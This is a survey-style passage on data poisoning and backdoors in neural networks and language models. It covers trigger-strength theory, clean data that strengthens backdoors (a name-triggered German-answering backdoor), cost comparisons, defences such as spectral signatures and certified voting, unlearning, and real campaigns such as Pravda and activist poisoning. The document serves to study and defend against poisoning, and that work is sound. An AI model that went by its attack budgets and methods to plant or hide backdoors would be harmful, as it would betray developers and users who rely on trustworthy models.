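Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study the trade-off in the example with marked numbers, where a fainter mark needed more poison. Let π be the poisoned share of one class and α the strength of the trigger. For a small π, they calculate the trigger strength required for a given success rate:

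> a linear model that can't learn new features: α is proportional to 1/π^(1/2)
>
> a model with one feature that adapts to the trigger: α is proportional to 1/π^(1/4)

If the attacker's share of the training data falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger to work on the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger to work on the model that learns a feature. The second model develops a detector for the trigger whose response grows with the square of the trigger's strength, so a moderately strong trigger produces a much larger response than it would in a linear model. In experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers than networks whose features were frozen.

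The theory fits the finding that a small share of poisoned examples can be enough, but it doesn't predict that the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows. If the attacker adds the same number of examples to a dataset 100 times larger, their share falls by a factor of 100, and in theory the trigger must be about three times stronger. Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger and found that the attack didn't become less effective.

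### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which extra clean data strengthens a backdoor, although one would expect it to weaken the backdoor or have no effect.

Their main experiment relies on the fact that a language model can pick up a habit from another copy of itself by training on text that seems unrelated. The researchers told one copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the second copy answered 72% of the prompts containing the name Michael in German, and none of the others. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at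 most 4% of answers were in German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model links German to "Michael" because the clean data provides a contrast. If every training example contains both the number task and the name, the data doesn't show which of them goes with German, and the model tends to link German to the task. Clean examples, which contain the same task without the name, rule out that link.

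The effect also occurs in a network trained to classify digits, so it doesn't depend on language models or on this odd property. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The network also trained on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When test images of those four digits carried the patch, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

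Many other experiments already include such contrast. BadNets keeps the unmarked original of every poisoned image, and Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned request in their Llama data with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and got a refusal. This may partly explain why more clean data made so little difference there. The effect has limits, though. Clean data that resembled the poison helped most, and attacks with too few poisoned examples failed however much clean data the researchers added. In one run without any clean data, a different model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists.

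### A trigger that makes everything fail

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned model produces gibberish only after the trigger and has to write normally the rest of the time. The attack is therefore a backdoor by the definition based on two distributions, although it damages availability, as indiscriminate attacks do.

Gu and colleagues built a backdoor into a traffic-sign classifier by giving marked signs random wrong labels in the training data. The poisoned network classified 1.3% of marked signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for a clean network. On unmarked signs, the poisoned network's accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% for the clean one.

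The harm from such an attack depends on how often the trigger appears, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. If the attacker can place the trigger on a web page that many chatbots read, many users will get gibberish. If the trigger is a string of characters that nobody types, the model may work normally for years.

### A trigger that people type by themselves

The trigger "Michael" is harder to classify. An attacker can add the name to any prompt, as with any other trigger. But people called Michael will also activate the backdoor when they introduce themselves, just as people who wear sunglasses can set off a sunglasses trigger. For people called Michael, the backdoor works like a group attack whose filter function selects every prompt containing the name.

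Hu and colleagues chose a trigger of this kind. Their more effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. The attacker then needs no access to the model's inputs. After the first stage of later training, the backdoor worked about as well on paths absent from the poisoned data (92.0%) as on paths it contained (92.2%), so the model had learned a general pattern. Souly and colleagues mention an even broader possible trigger, a writing style shared by people from one socio-economic group.

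One way to distinguish a backdoor from a group attack is to ask whether the attacker could add the trigger to any input without changing the request. A greeting from Michael can precede any question, so the name works as a backdoor trigger even though it also singles out a group. A topic fails this test because adding vaccines to a question about train times changes the question. If a model misbehaves whenever users bring up vaccines, the attack is therefore better described as a group attack, much like one that teaches a model a false belief without any trigger.

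## Whether narrower attacks need less poison and escape notice

According to a common argument, narrow attacks are more dangerous than broad ones because they need less poison and are harder to notice. An attacker who wants one wrong answer has to change less of the model than an attacker who wants thousands, so a little poison should be enough. The model's other answers stay right, so its accuracy on clean data hardly changes and routine testing doesn't detect the attack.

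Researchers have claimed both that narrower attacks need less poison and that they escape notice. Jagielski and colleagues consider availability attacks to require a lot of poisoned data, and *SAGE* points out that overall accuracy does not reveal an attack on a single input or a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test data.

The claim that narrower attacks need less poison overlooks that most narrow attackers need the other predictions to stay right. This requirement can increase the amount of poison needed or even make the attack impossible. In the example with six numbers, no amount of poison can make the classifier that compares means misclassify the number 9 alone. If the attacker doesn't care about side effects, causing a single error never takes more poison than causing general failure, because poison that ruins every prediction also ruins the chosen one.

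### What each kind of attack has cost

Tran, Li and Madry (2018, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*) planted a backdoor with 250 altered images. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*) lowered a network's overall accuracy by almost 20 points with 1,250. The table lists these and other attacks on the same collection of photographs, CIFAR-10.

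| Kind of attack | Number of poisoned images | Share of the training set | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable data | 50,000, altered | 100% | Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 19.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| Indiscriminate | 1,250 | 2.5% | Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 89.2% after retraining without the poison | Pawelczyk and colleagues |
| Targeted | 500, altered | 1% | Gradient matching changed the chosen prediction in 75–100% of trials | *SAGE* |
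| Subpopulation | 181, mislabelled and added | 0.7% of the clean images | Accuracy in the five worst-hit groups fell by 61.6 points on average | Jagielski and colleagues |
| Backdoor | 250, altered | 0.5% | The network misclassified over 90% of marked images | Tran and colleagues |

The two broadest attacks used the most poison, which is consistent with the argument that narrower attacks need less. But the narrowest attack, on a single photograph, used more than either the backdoor or the attack on a group. One reason is that its poisoned images had to keep their correct labels and look almost unchanged, while Jagielski and colleagues could simply mislabel photographs. Tramèr and colleagues destroyed a model's confidence in one correct answer with just 16 mislabelled copies of a picture. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one correctly labelled image per target, because the attacker already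 had the victim's feature extractor. Causing one wrong answer can therefore take one poisoned image or 500. Xu and colleagues found that the amount of poison needed also varies between targets attacked in the same way.

Attackers who use less poison often need to know more. In *SAGE*'s tests, two of the three targeted attacks required the victim's exact pretrained feature extractor, and gradient matching required the victim's architecture and training procedure. The strongest indiscriminate attacks assume just as much knowledge of the model, but unlike some narrower attacks, they don't need the test input in advance.

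Counting errors also changes the comparison in the table. A loss of 19.6 points means about 1,960 extra mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs, or more than one and a half for each poisoned image. The targeted attacker used 500 images to cause one mistake.

Converting all the budgets to shares of the dataset or to numbers of examples doesn't make them comparable, because the attacks depend on dataset size in different ways. Indiscriminate poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the whole training set, as in Kearns and Li's limit. An attack on a group depends on the number of mislabelled examples relative to the group's own examples, so a small share of the dataset may just mean that the group is rare. Simple backdoors in language models seem to depend mostly on the number of poisoned documents, since 250 were enough at every size tested.

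If CIFAR-10 grew a hundredfold, to five million images, and every group grew in proportion, an indiscriminate attacker who needed 2.5% of the data would have to supply 125,000 images, and the group attacker about 18,000. The backdoor attacker might still need only 250 if image classifiers behave like language models in this respect, which the experiments in the table didn't test. Narrow attacks may therefore have a much larger advantage on web-scale datasets than on the small ones that researchers usually poison.

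### Traces in the training data

Routine testing misses most narrow attacks and can even make the poisoned model look better. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process program code, backdoors worked every time with 1% of the training data poisoned, and a developer comparing models might have preferred the poisoned one.

Some broad attacks would pass the same tests. A developer notices a fall in accuracy only if they know what accuracy to expect. Someone who had never trained a clean digit classifier might have been satisfied with the 98% accuracy that remained after the total gradient attack.

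Developers can also look for poison in the training data, where each kind of attack leaves different traces. Indiscriminate poison often lies where examples with its label don't normally appear. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that blends several examples of one class and gives the blend the label of another. The blends lie unusually close to one another, near the centre of the class they came from. One of the paper's filters flags examples whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is too small. On digits and CIFAR-10, it found all the poison and flagged no clean examples. The researchers designed it after studying this attack, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would work against others.

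An attack on a group leaves a cluster of examples with the wrong label. A person who checks labels can notice them, but a statistical filter may discard the genuine examples instead of the poisoned ones, as TRIM did.

Clean-label poison passes a check of the labels. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poison that altered images without changing their labels. But in a network's feature space, such an image may lie among examples of another class. A filter called Deep k-NN looks for these images by comparing each image's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbours.

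Backdoor poison has something in common by design, because the network has to learn the trigger from it. Tran and colleagues used this to detect it, in a method called spectral signatures. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes how to compute the score:

1. Take the features of all training examples with the same label from one of the network's intermediate layers.
2. Subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the remaining values vary most.
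4. Measure how far each example lies along that direction, and flag those with unusually high scores.

In the example of the six numbers with a second value, the mark, class A contained 1, 2 and 3 after the attack, each with a mark of 0, and a poisoned 8 with a mark of 10. The average is 3.5 with a mark of 2.5, and the examples vary most in the direction of about (0.52, 0.85), which is mostly along the mark. In that direction, the three genuine examples lie 3.4, 2.9 and 2.4 from the average, and the poisoned one lies 8.7 away.

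On CIFAR-10, filtering with this score often removed all of the poison. After retraining, marked images fooled the network at a rate within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. But the attack used visible triggers and wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on correctly labelled poison that doesn't show the trigger. The researchers specified which class contained the poison. Of that class's 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and they set the filter to flag 135. Flagging 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images. For most pairs of classes the filter caught none, because the poisoned images' features hardly differed from those of clean ones. Both attacks are backdoors, so breadth doesn't explain why one was easier to detect.

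### Cleaning a dataset with 22 checked examples

Many data-cleaning methods need hundreds or thousands of examples that the developer knows to be clean. *SAGE* needs only 22 images that an expert has examined closely, two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two that the expert has confirmed as poisoned. Using a feature extractor trained on a separate set of photographs, the method gives each remaining training image i a score:

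> estimated chance that i is poisoned = (sum of exp(τ · sim(i, j)) over the verified poisoned images j) ÷ (the same sum over all 22 verified images)

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two images' features, and τ controls how much more weight the most similar images get. If τ is 13, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all the clean ones scores 83%. The method discards every image that scores at least 50%.

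The researchers tested the defence on three targeted attacks, each with 500 poisoned images. It removed at least 480 of them on average, along with about 270 to 510 clean images. The attacks succeeded in 15–100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with it. When the expert's clean examples came from random classes instead of two from each class, the defence removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

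The cleaning may not explain the whole fall in attack success. Against gradient matching with the smallest alterations, Deep k-NN removed only 205 images, 19 of them poisoned. Yet the attack's success fell from 75% to 10%, and the network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Losing 205 of 50,000 images can hardly explain a five-point drop in accuracy, so something else probably differed between the defended and undefended networks. If so, that difference may also explain part of the fall in attack success.

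Attack success rates don't show how much data a filter discards. A filter called EPIC held the success rate of the gradient matching attack to between 5% and 10%, but it discarded about 40% of the training set, including fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned images.

Backdoors were harder to remove than attacks on single photographs. Four clean-label backdoors, each poisoning 1% of the training set, succeeded on 90–94% of marked images before cleaning with SAGE and on 13–46% afterward. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the 250 poisoned images in one targeted attack, which then succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six.

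Attacks designed around a known filter have got past it before, and the researchers haven't yet tested SAGE against such attacks.

### A guarantee for each prediction

Since any filter may miss some poison, other researchers have designed training methods that limit what the missed examples can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use neural networks in the kind of vote that also appears in Hanneke and colleagues' proof, with a separate model for each part of the training set. Suppose there are 50 parts, and 30 models classify a photograph as a cat while 20 classify it as a dog. Each added example reaches only one model, so after four of them the worst possible result is 26 to 24, and the answer is still "cat". A fifth could produce a tie. In general:

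> examples that an answer withstands = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

If the runner-up would win a tie, the calculation must subtract 1 from the lead before dividing. The guarantee also covers removed examples. An altered example counts as two changes because the attacker in effect removes one example and adds another, which may go into a different part.

Each example's part has to depend only on the example itself, because otherwise one added example could push many others into different parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. They also fix the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so that the same part always produces the same model.

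Using more parts means that the attacker has to change more votes, but each model learns from less data:

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
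| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |

An image counts in the last column only if the vote also classifies it correctly, so the last row has no value there. On CIFAR-10, the vote is much less accurate than a single ResNet-18 trained on all the data, which reaches about 95%, although part of the gap may come from the different network. In return, the proof covers nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set, for half of the test images. The targeted attacks in SAGE's tests altered 500 images. The vote might withstand many of those attacks in practice, but with 50 parts the proof can never cover more than 25 changes.

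If the attacker can change only labels, the guarantee reduces accuracy much less. Each model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only from its own part of the data to learn to classify them. With 1,000 parts, the guarantee covered up to 392 flipped labels for half of CIFAR-10's test images, and the models' vote was 89.02% accurate.

A narrow attacker has no advantage against this kind of guarantee, because it applies to each input separately and holds even if the attacker prepares different poison for every photograph. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. This condition is needed because the proof ensures only that the poison doesn't change the answer to an image containing the trigger,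 not that the answer is correct.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by letting each part of the data contribute to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that voting among models comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if each model needs as few examples as possible to learn. If this holds, further gains would have to come mainly from models that need less data, rather than from better ways of splitting the data.

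### A limit on total damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, limit the average damage instead. Their developer first discards outliers, for example everything too far from the centre of its class, and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows all of this and adds poison equal to a share ε of the n clean examples. For any model θ, let

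> U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × the highest loss θ has on any example that the filter would accept

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so that model's total loss divided by n can't exceed U(θ) for any other model θ. Losses are never negative, so its average loss on the clean data alone can't exceed U(θ) either. The researchers look for the θ that gives the lowest limit. Their search repeatedly finds the acceptable example that the current model fits worst, then adjusts the model to fit it better. These examples form an attack, which shows how close the limit is to the damage an attacker could cause.

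Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any acceptable example. With 3% poison, the trained model's average loss is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2, or 0.11. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the model gets at most 11% of the clean examples wrong.

Applying this limit to new data requires assuming that the dataset is large enough for training and test losses to be similar, and that the filter does not discard important genuine examples.

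With a filter that used the true centres of the classes, even poison equal to 30% of the clean data couldn't raise the error above 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s, or above 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. The worst attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues found produced errors of 4% or less. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the many irrelevant features in the reviews, which let an attacker do more harm while staying within the filter's limits.

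A real developer has to estimate the centres from data that may be poisoned. The digits and the animal photographs remained provably safe with up to 5% poison, but 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%.

A guaranteed limit on a model's overall error rate protects against general failure much better than against narrow attacks. Even if a model is guaranteed to misread at most 7% of handwritten digits, all the errors could be on digits written by one person.

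### The exact worst case for a very small model

For very small models, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* can determine whether a search found no attack because the model is robust or because the search was incomplete. It expresses the entire training run as one optimisation problem. Each training example has a variable that equals 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the attacker's budget. Other equations describe each training step and the final test.

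A solver then calculates lower and upper bounds on the worst-case damage. Every solution it finds is a working attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. By loosening some of the constraints, it also calculates a level of damage that no attack can exceed. When an attack reaches that level, it is provably the worst possible.

The experiments used linear models and 80 to 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour which label flips were worst only if the budget was below six flips. There are about 1.2 billion ways to flip six labels out of 100. For larger budgets, the solver still produced a valid limit but couldn't show that any attack reached it. Each result applies to only one set of starting parameters and one order of the training data.

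The researchers tested only attacks on general accuracy and on the training process itself, but they explain how to adapt the method to targeted attacks and backdoors. The adapted method could give the exact minimum amount of poison that a narrow attack and a broad attack each need on the same model, a comparison that existing experiments can't provide.

### Removing poison after training

A developer who discovers poison after training can remove it and retrain. Machine unlearning aims for the same result with less computation, by adjusting the finished model to behave as if it had never learned from certain examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. No method removed the effects of every kind of poison.

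The simplest method, further training on the remaining clean data, repaired most of the indiscriminate damage. It raised the accuracy of the network with 1,250 poisoned images in its training data from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed to undo targeted attacks. A plausible reason is that a broadly damaged network makes many mistakes on clean data, which further training can correct, while a network with one planted error already fits the clean data well.

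Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the parameters further than ordinary examples do, and in a direction perpendicular to the steps that clean data produces. If so, training on clean data would have little effect on the perpendicular part of the change. Experiments with simple linear models support both ideas. Reversing the training steps for the poisoned examples worked better against targeted poison in the image network, but it lowered the accuracy of the network with indiscriminate poison to chance level.

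*MUBox* (2025) found that the results of removing poisoned data depend heavily on the type and setting of the attack. One removal method no longer preserved the model's accuracy when the number of flipped labels to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

These tests assume that the developer has found all the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) consider a developer who has found only some of it. Even full retraining can then fail, because the remaining poison can plant the trigger again. If an attacker hid 500 documents like those Souly and colleagues used and the developer found half, the other 250 could still be enough to plant it. Schoepf and Foster's method starts from the known poison and weakens the parameters that matter most for it. It lowered the models' accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

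### What survives of the argument

The claim that narrow attacks need less poison holds best for simple backdoors and attacks on rare groups, and it probably matters most for very large datasets. It isn't a general rule, because changing a single prediction can take more poison than planting a backdoor. The attacker may also need detailed knowledge of the victim's model.

Narrow attacks escape notice in tests of clean accuracy, but not necessarily in inspections of the training data. Whether an inspection finds the poison depends more on how the attacker made it than on how many predictions it affects.

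Even if narrower attacks always needed less poison and escaped notice, they wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous, because danger also depends on the harm an attack does. An attacker trying to delay a competitor's product may want the system to fail on everyone, but that wouldn't help someone trying to get one face past a camera, because the owner would switch the system off.

A model with one planted error can fit clean data almost perfectly, so testing it on clean data doesn't reveal the error. The experiments on unlearning suggest that further training on clean data may not correct it either, a concern the usual argument leaves out.

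## Poisoning outside experiments

Most of the experiments described so far start with the poison already in the victim's training data. A real attacker has to get it there, often without knowing who will collect the data or what they will filter out.

### How much training data an outsider could reach

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. The content at an address can change between the day the maintainers compile the list and the day a developer uses it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. To check whether people still download such collections, they monitored some of the addresses in ten collections and counted over 800 downloads that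 an attacker could have poisoned.

Poisoning 0.01% of a dataset would hardly affect a model's overall accuracy, but it is more than some narrow attacks need. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, without changing the captions. The model they trained on it misclassified one chosen image as the class they wanted in 60% of attempts.

Wikipedia has a similar weakness, because developers train on periodic copies of it. A false edit that is live when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy, even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages. They expect editing limits and bans to keep attackers from reaching these shares.

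Six of the ten image collections now come with a digital fingerprint of each picture, which lets a downloader discard any picture that has changed. The check also discards pictures with harmless changes, because even resizing a picture changes its fingerprint. In one collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three collections that appeared after the paper's first release had no fingerprints. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness in Wikipedia's copies. Carlini and colleagues had suggested a delay to give editors time to remove false edits.

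Language models learn mostly from general web pages, many of them from Common Crawl, a public archive. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would end up in a training set. They simulated the planting and multiplied three shares:

> 3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the developer's filters = about 0.13%

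At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. This probably understates the difficulty, because the 3.4% includes any pages that would reject the comment, and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues used each contained several hundred random tokens.

The filters also affect some kinds of poison more than others. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed gibberish strings, but about two-thirds of the planted claims favouring one company over another kept their meaning. A plausible falsehood about one subject may therefore reach a model more easily than text meant to make the model fail outright. Later instruction training weakened the effect of such claims, especially in larger models.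 About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

### Documented cases

Showing that a real poisoning attack worked requires evidence that somebody altered training data, that they did it on purpose, and that the trained model behaved differently as a result. Evidence that a dataset could be poisoned is not enough. None of the cases below has good public evidence on all three points.

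| Case | What the attackers wanted to affect | Did training data change? | Was it deliberate? | Did a trained model's behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports to Gmail, 2017–18 | Spam in general | Probably | Yes, according to Google | No public figure |
| Tay, 2016 | Conversations in general | Probably, to an unknown extent | Yes | Output changed, but partly without training |
| Mislabelled pictures in image search, 2020 | One search phrase | Not shown | Apparently | Search results changed |
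| Pravda network | Topics of interest to Russia | Its pages are in Common Crawl, but their use in training is not shown | Likely | Not shown |
| Nightshade | Chosen subjects in image generators | Unknown for commercial models | Yes | Only in researchers' tests |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Language models in general | Unknown | Yes | Not shown |
| Reddit group r/poison, 2026 | Language models in general, through false claims | Unknown | Yes | One search summary changed |

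In 2004, researchers began to test whether spammers could confuse a filter by padding their messages with ordinary words. Padding that only gets one message delivered is evasion, but it becomes poisoning when the user marks the message as spam and the filter learns from those words. Stern, Mason and Shepherd found that training and testing a filter on spam padded with common English words made it block more legitimate mail. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

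Evidence of actual attacks came later. Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous but less clear case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, intending it to learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it, blaming a coordinated attack by some of its users. But Tay posted some of the offensive messages because users had told it to repeat their words, which requires no training. There is no public account of how Tay learned, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of its behaviour came from poisoned data.

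In 2020, a Google image search for "Jewish baby strollers" returned pictures of portable barbecues. News reports traced this antisemitic joke to users of an extremist forum who had posted the pictures under that description. Google blamed a data void, a topic with so little genuine material on the web that a few misleading pages can dominate the results. A search engine can return such pictures straight from its index, so the incident doesn't show that anyone changed what a model had learned.

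### Did chatbots learn from the Pravda network?

The dispute over Pravda centres on the same ambiguity. Pravda is a network of about 150 websites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, puts their output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

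The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing falsehoods in bulk to influence language models. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group explains that Pravda's websites were so hard for people to use that their main purpose seemed to be automated distribution. This is only indirect evidence of LLM grooming, and the group claimed only a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

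Evidence of intent is more direct for a different Russian operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions. The plans include reference websites built for AI developers to scrape into their training data, but they don't show whether any model learned from the sites.

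Much of the public debate has been about how often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised that study for using obscure questions and withholding the full list. Its own test, in April 2025, used 13 questions, put repeatedly to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that chatbots cited the network in 2 of 30 queries in a German broadcaster's test.

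GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) later reported that two newer models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and counted claims from many sites besides Pravda. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the choice of questions and can't show whether the problem has grown.

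They also can't show whether the models learned the claims in training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article published that morning. GDI attributes its results to retrieval, and even NewsGuard, quoted in Meduza (2025), wrote that Pravda was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations in response to many kinds of question, whereas nearly all the citations came in response to obscure questions. But poisoned training data could produce much the same pattern, because false articles about a subject that is rare in the data have few genuine ones to compete with. Someone could also exploit a data void on purpose.

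DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined training data more directly. Common Crawl contained 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but developers filter Common Crawl before using it. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from most of the articles, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023.

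It did find older Russian material in that model. Given the first sentence of a 2023 article by the state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Models memorise only some of what they train on, so those pages may still have been in the training data.

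A model's ability to recite an article also doesn't show that the article changed its other answers. Detecting such a change would require comparing the model's answers about the laboratories with those of a model trained without the article, which DFRLab didn't do. RT publishes for human readers, so its presence in training data isn't evidence of an attack on AI. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data for Uyghur, which could influence a model whether or not any government intended it.

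DFRLab cites Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can be enough to compromise a model, but that finding was about simple backdoors and doesn't show how many articles it takes to change a model's answers about Ukraine. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* already filter Russian state propaganda out of their training data and believe they were the first to do so.

### Poisoning as protest

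Artists and activists often announce their intentions, so there is no need to infer them. Artists have adopted Nightshade, the tool that alters pictures so that image generators trained on them learn to depict a subject wrongly, but Shan and colleagues' tests don't show how many altered pictures have reached a commercial model or survived its filters.

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has the broader aim, stated on its website, to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project gives website owners links they can hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty computer code. Landymore notes that it is not yet known how many websites will take part or whether companies can easily filter out the code.

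AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reported that the Reddit group r/poison had 46,000 followers by August 2026. Such groups post false stories, hoping that language models will learn them. They once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. As with Pravda, the claim may have come from retrieved web pages.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as making chatbots less useful in general. If language models behave like the classifiers in earlier experiments, this is unlikely to work on datasets this large. Planting a false claim about one person is more realistic, and the movement's best-known success so far was a claim of this kind. TechRadar also points out that systems trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks, such as those in hospitals and banks, may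 be easier to poison than the chatbots the activists target.

The activists' legal position is unclear. The essay *is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, reposted on SoylentNews, suggests that US or British computer-misuse laws might apply to them. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. After the 2026 amendments, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

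### Attacks that would leave no reports

These cases all became known because the attackers talked about them, the poison was publicly visible, or a company noticed a large campaign. A successful attack on a model's prediction for one photograph, or a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker types, might not come to light in any of these ways. The victim would see a single mistake and have little reason to suspect the training data. The public record therefore probably underrepresents narrow attacks relative to broad ones, and it can't show which kind is more common.

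In slides for a talk on web-scale poisoning, Carlini (2023) observed that some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared, but "almost no 'real' attacks". If investigators noticed only one narrow attack in a hundred, then out of 50 such attacks, all 50 would go unnoticed about 60% of the time. But the lack of reports is not evidence that hidden attacks are common, because there would also be none if no attacks had occurred.

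Searching the datasets can provide better evidence. Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections, distributed as lists of web addresses, for addresses that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. They found no sign of poisoning. In the smaller collection, the only match belonged to a domain reseller, which returned advertisements instead of the pictures. Their search couldn't have detected poison that was already there when the maintainers compiled the lists.

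## How reviews of the literature organise the attacks

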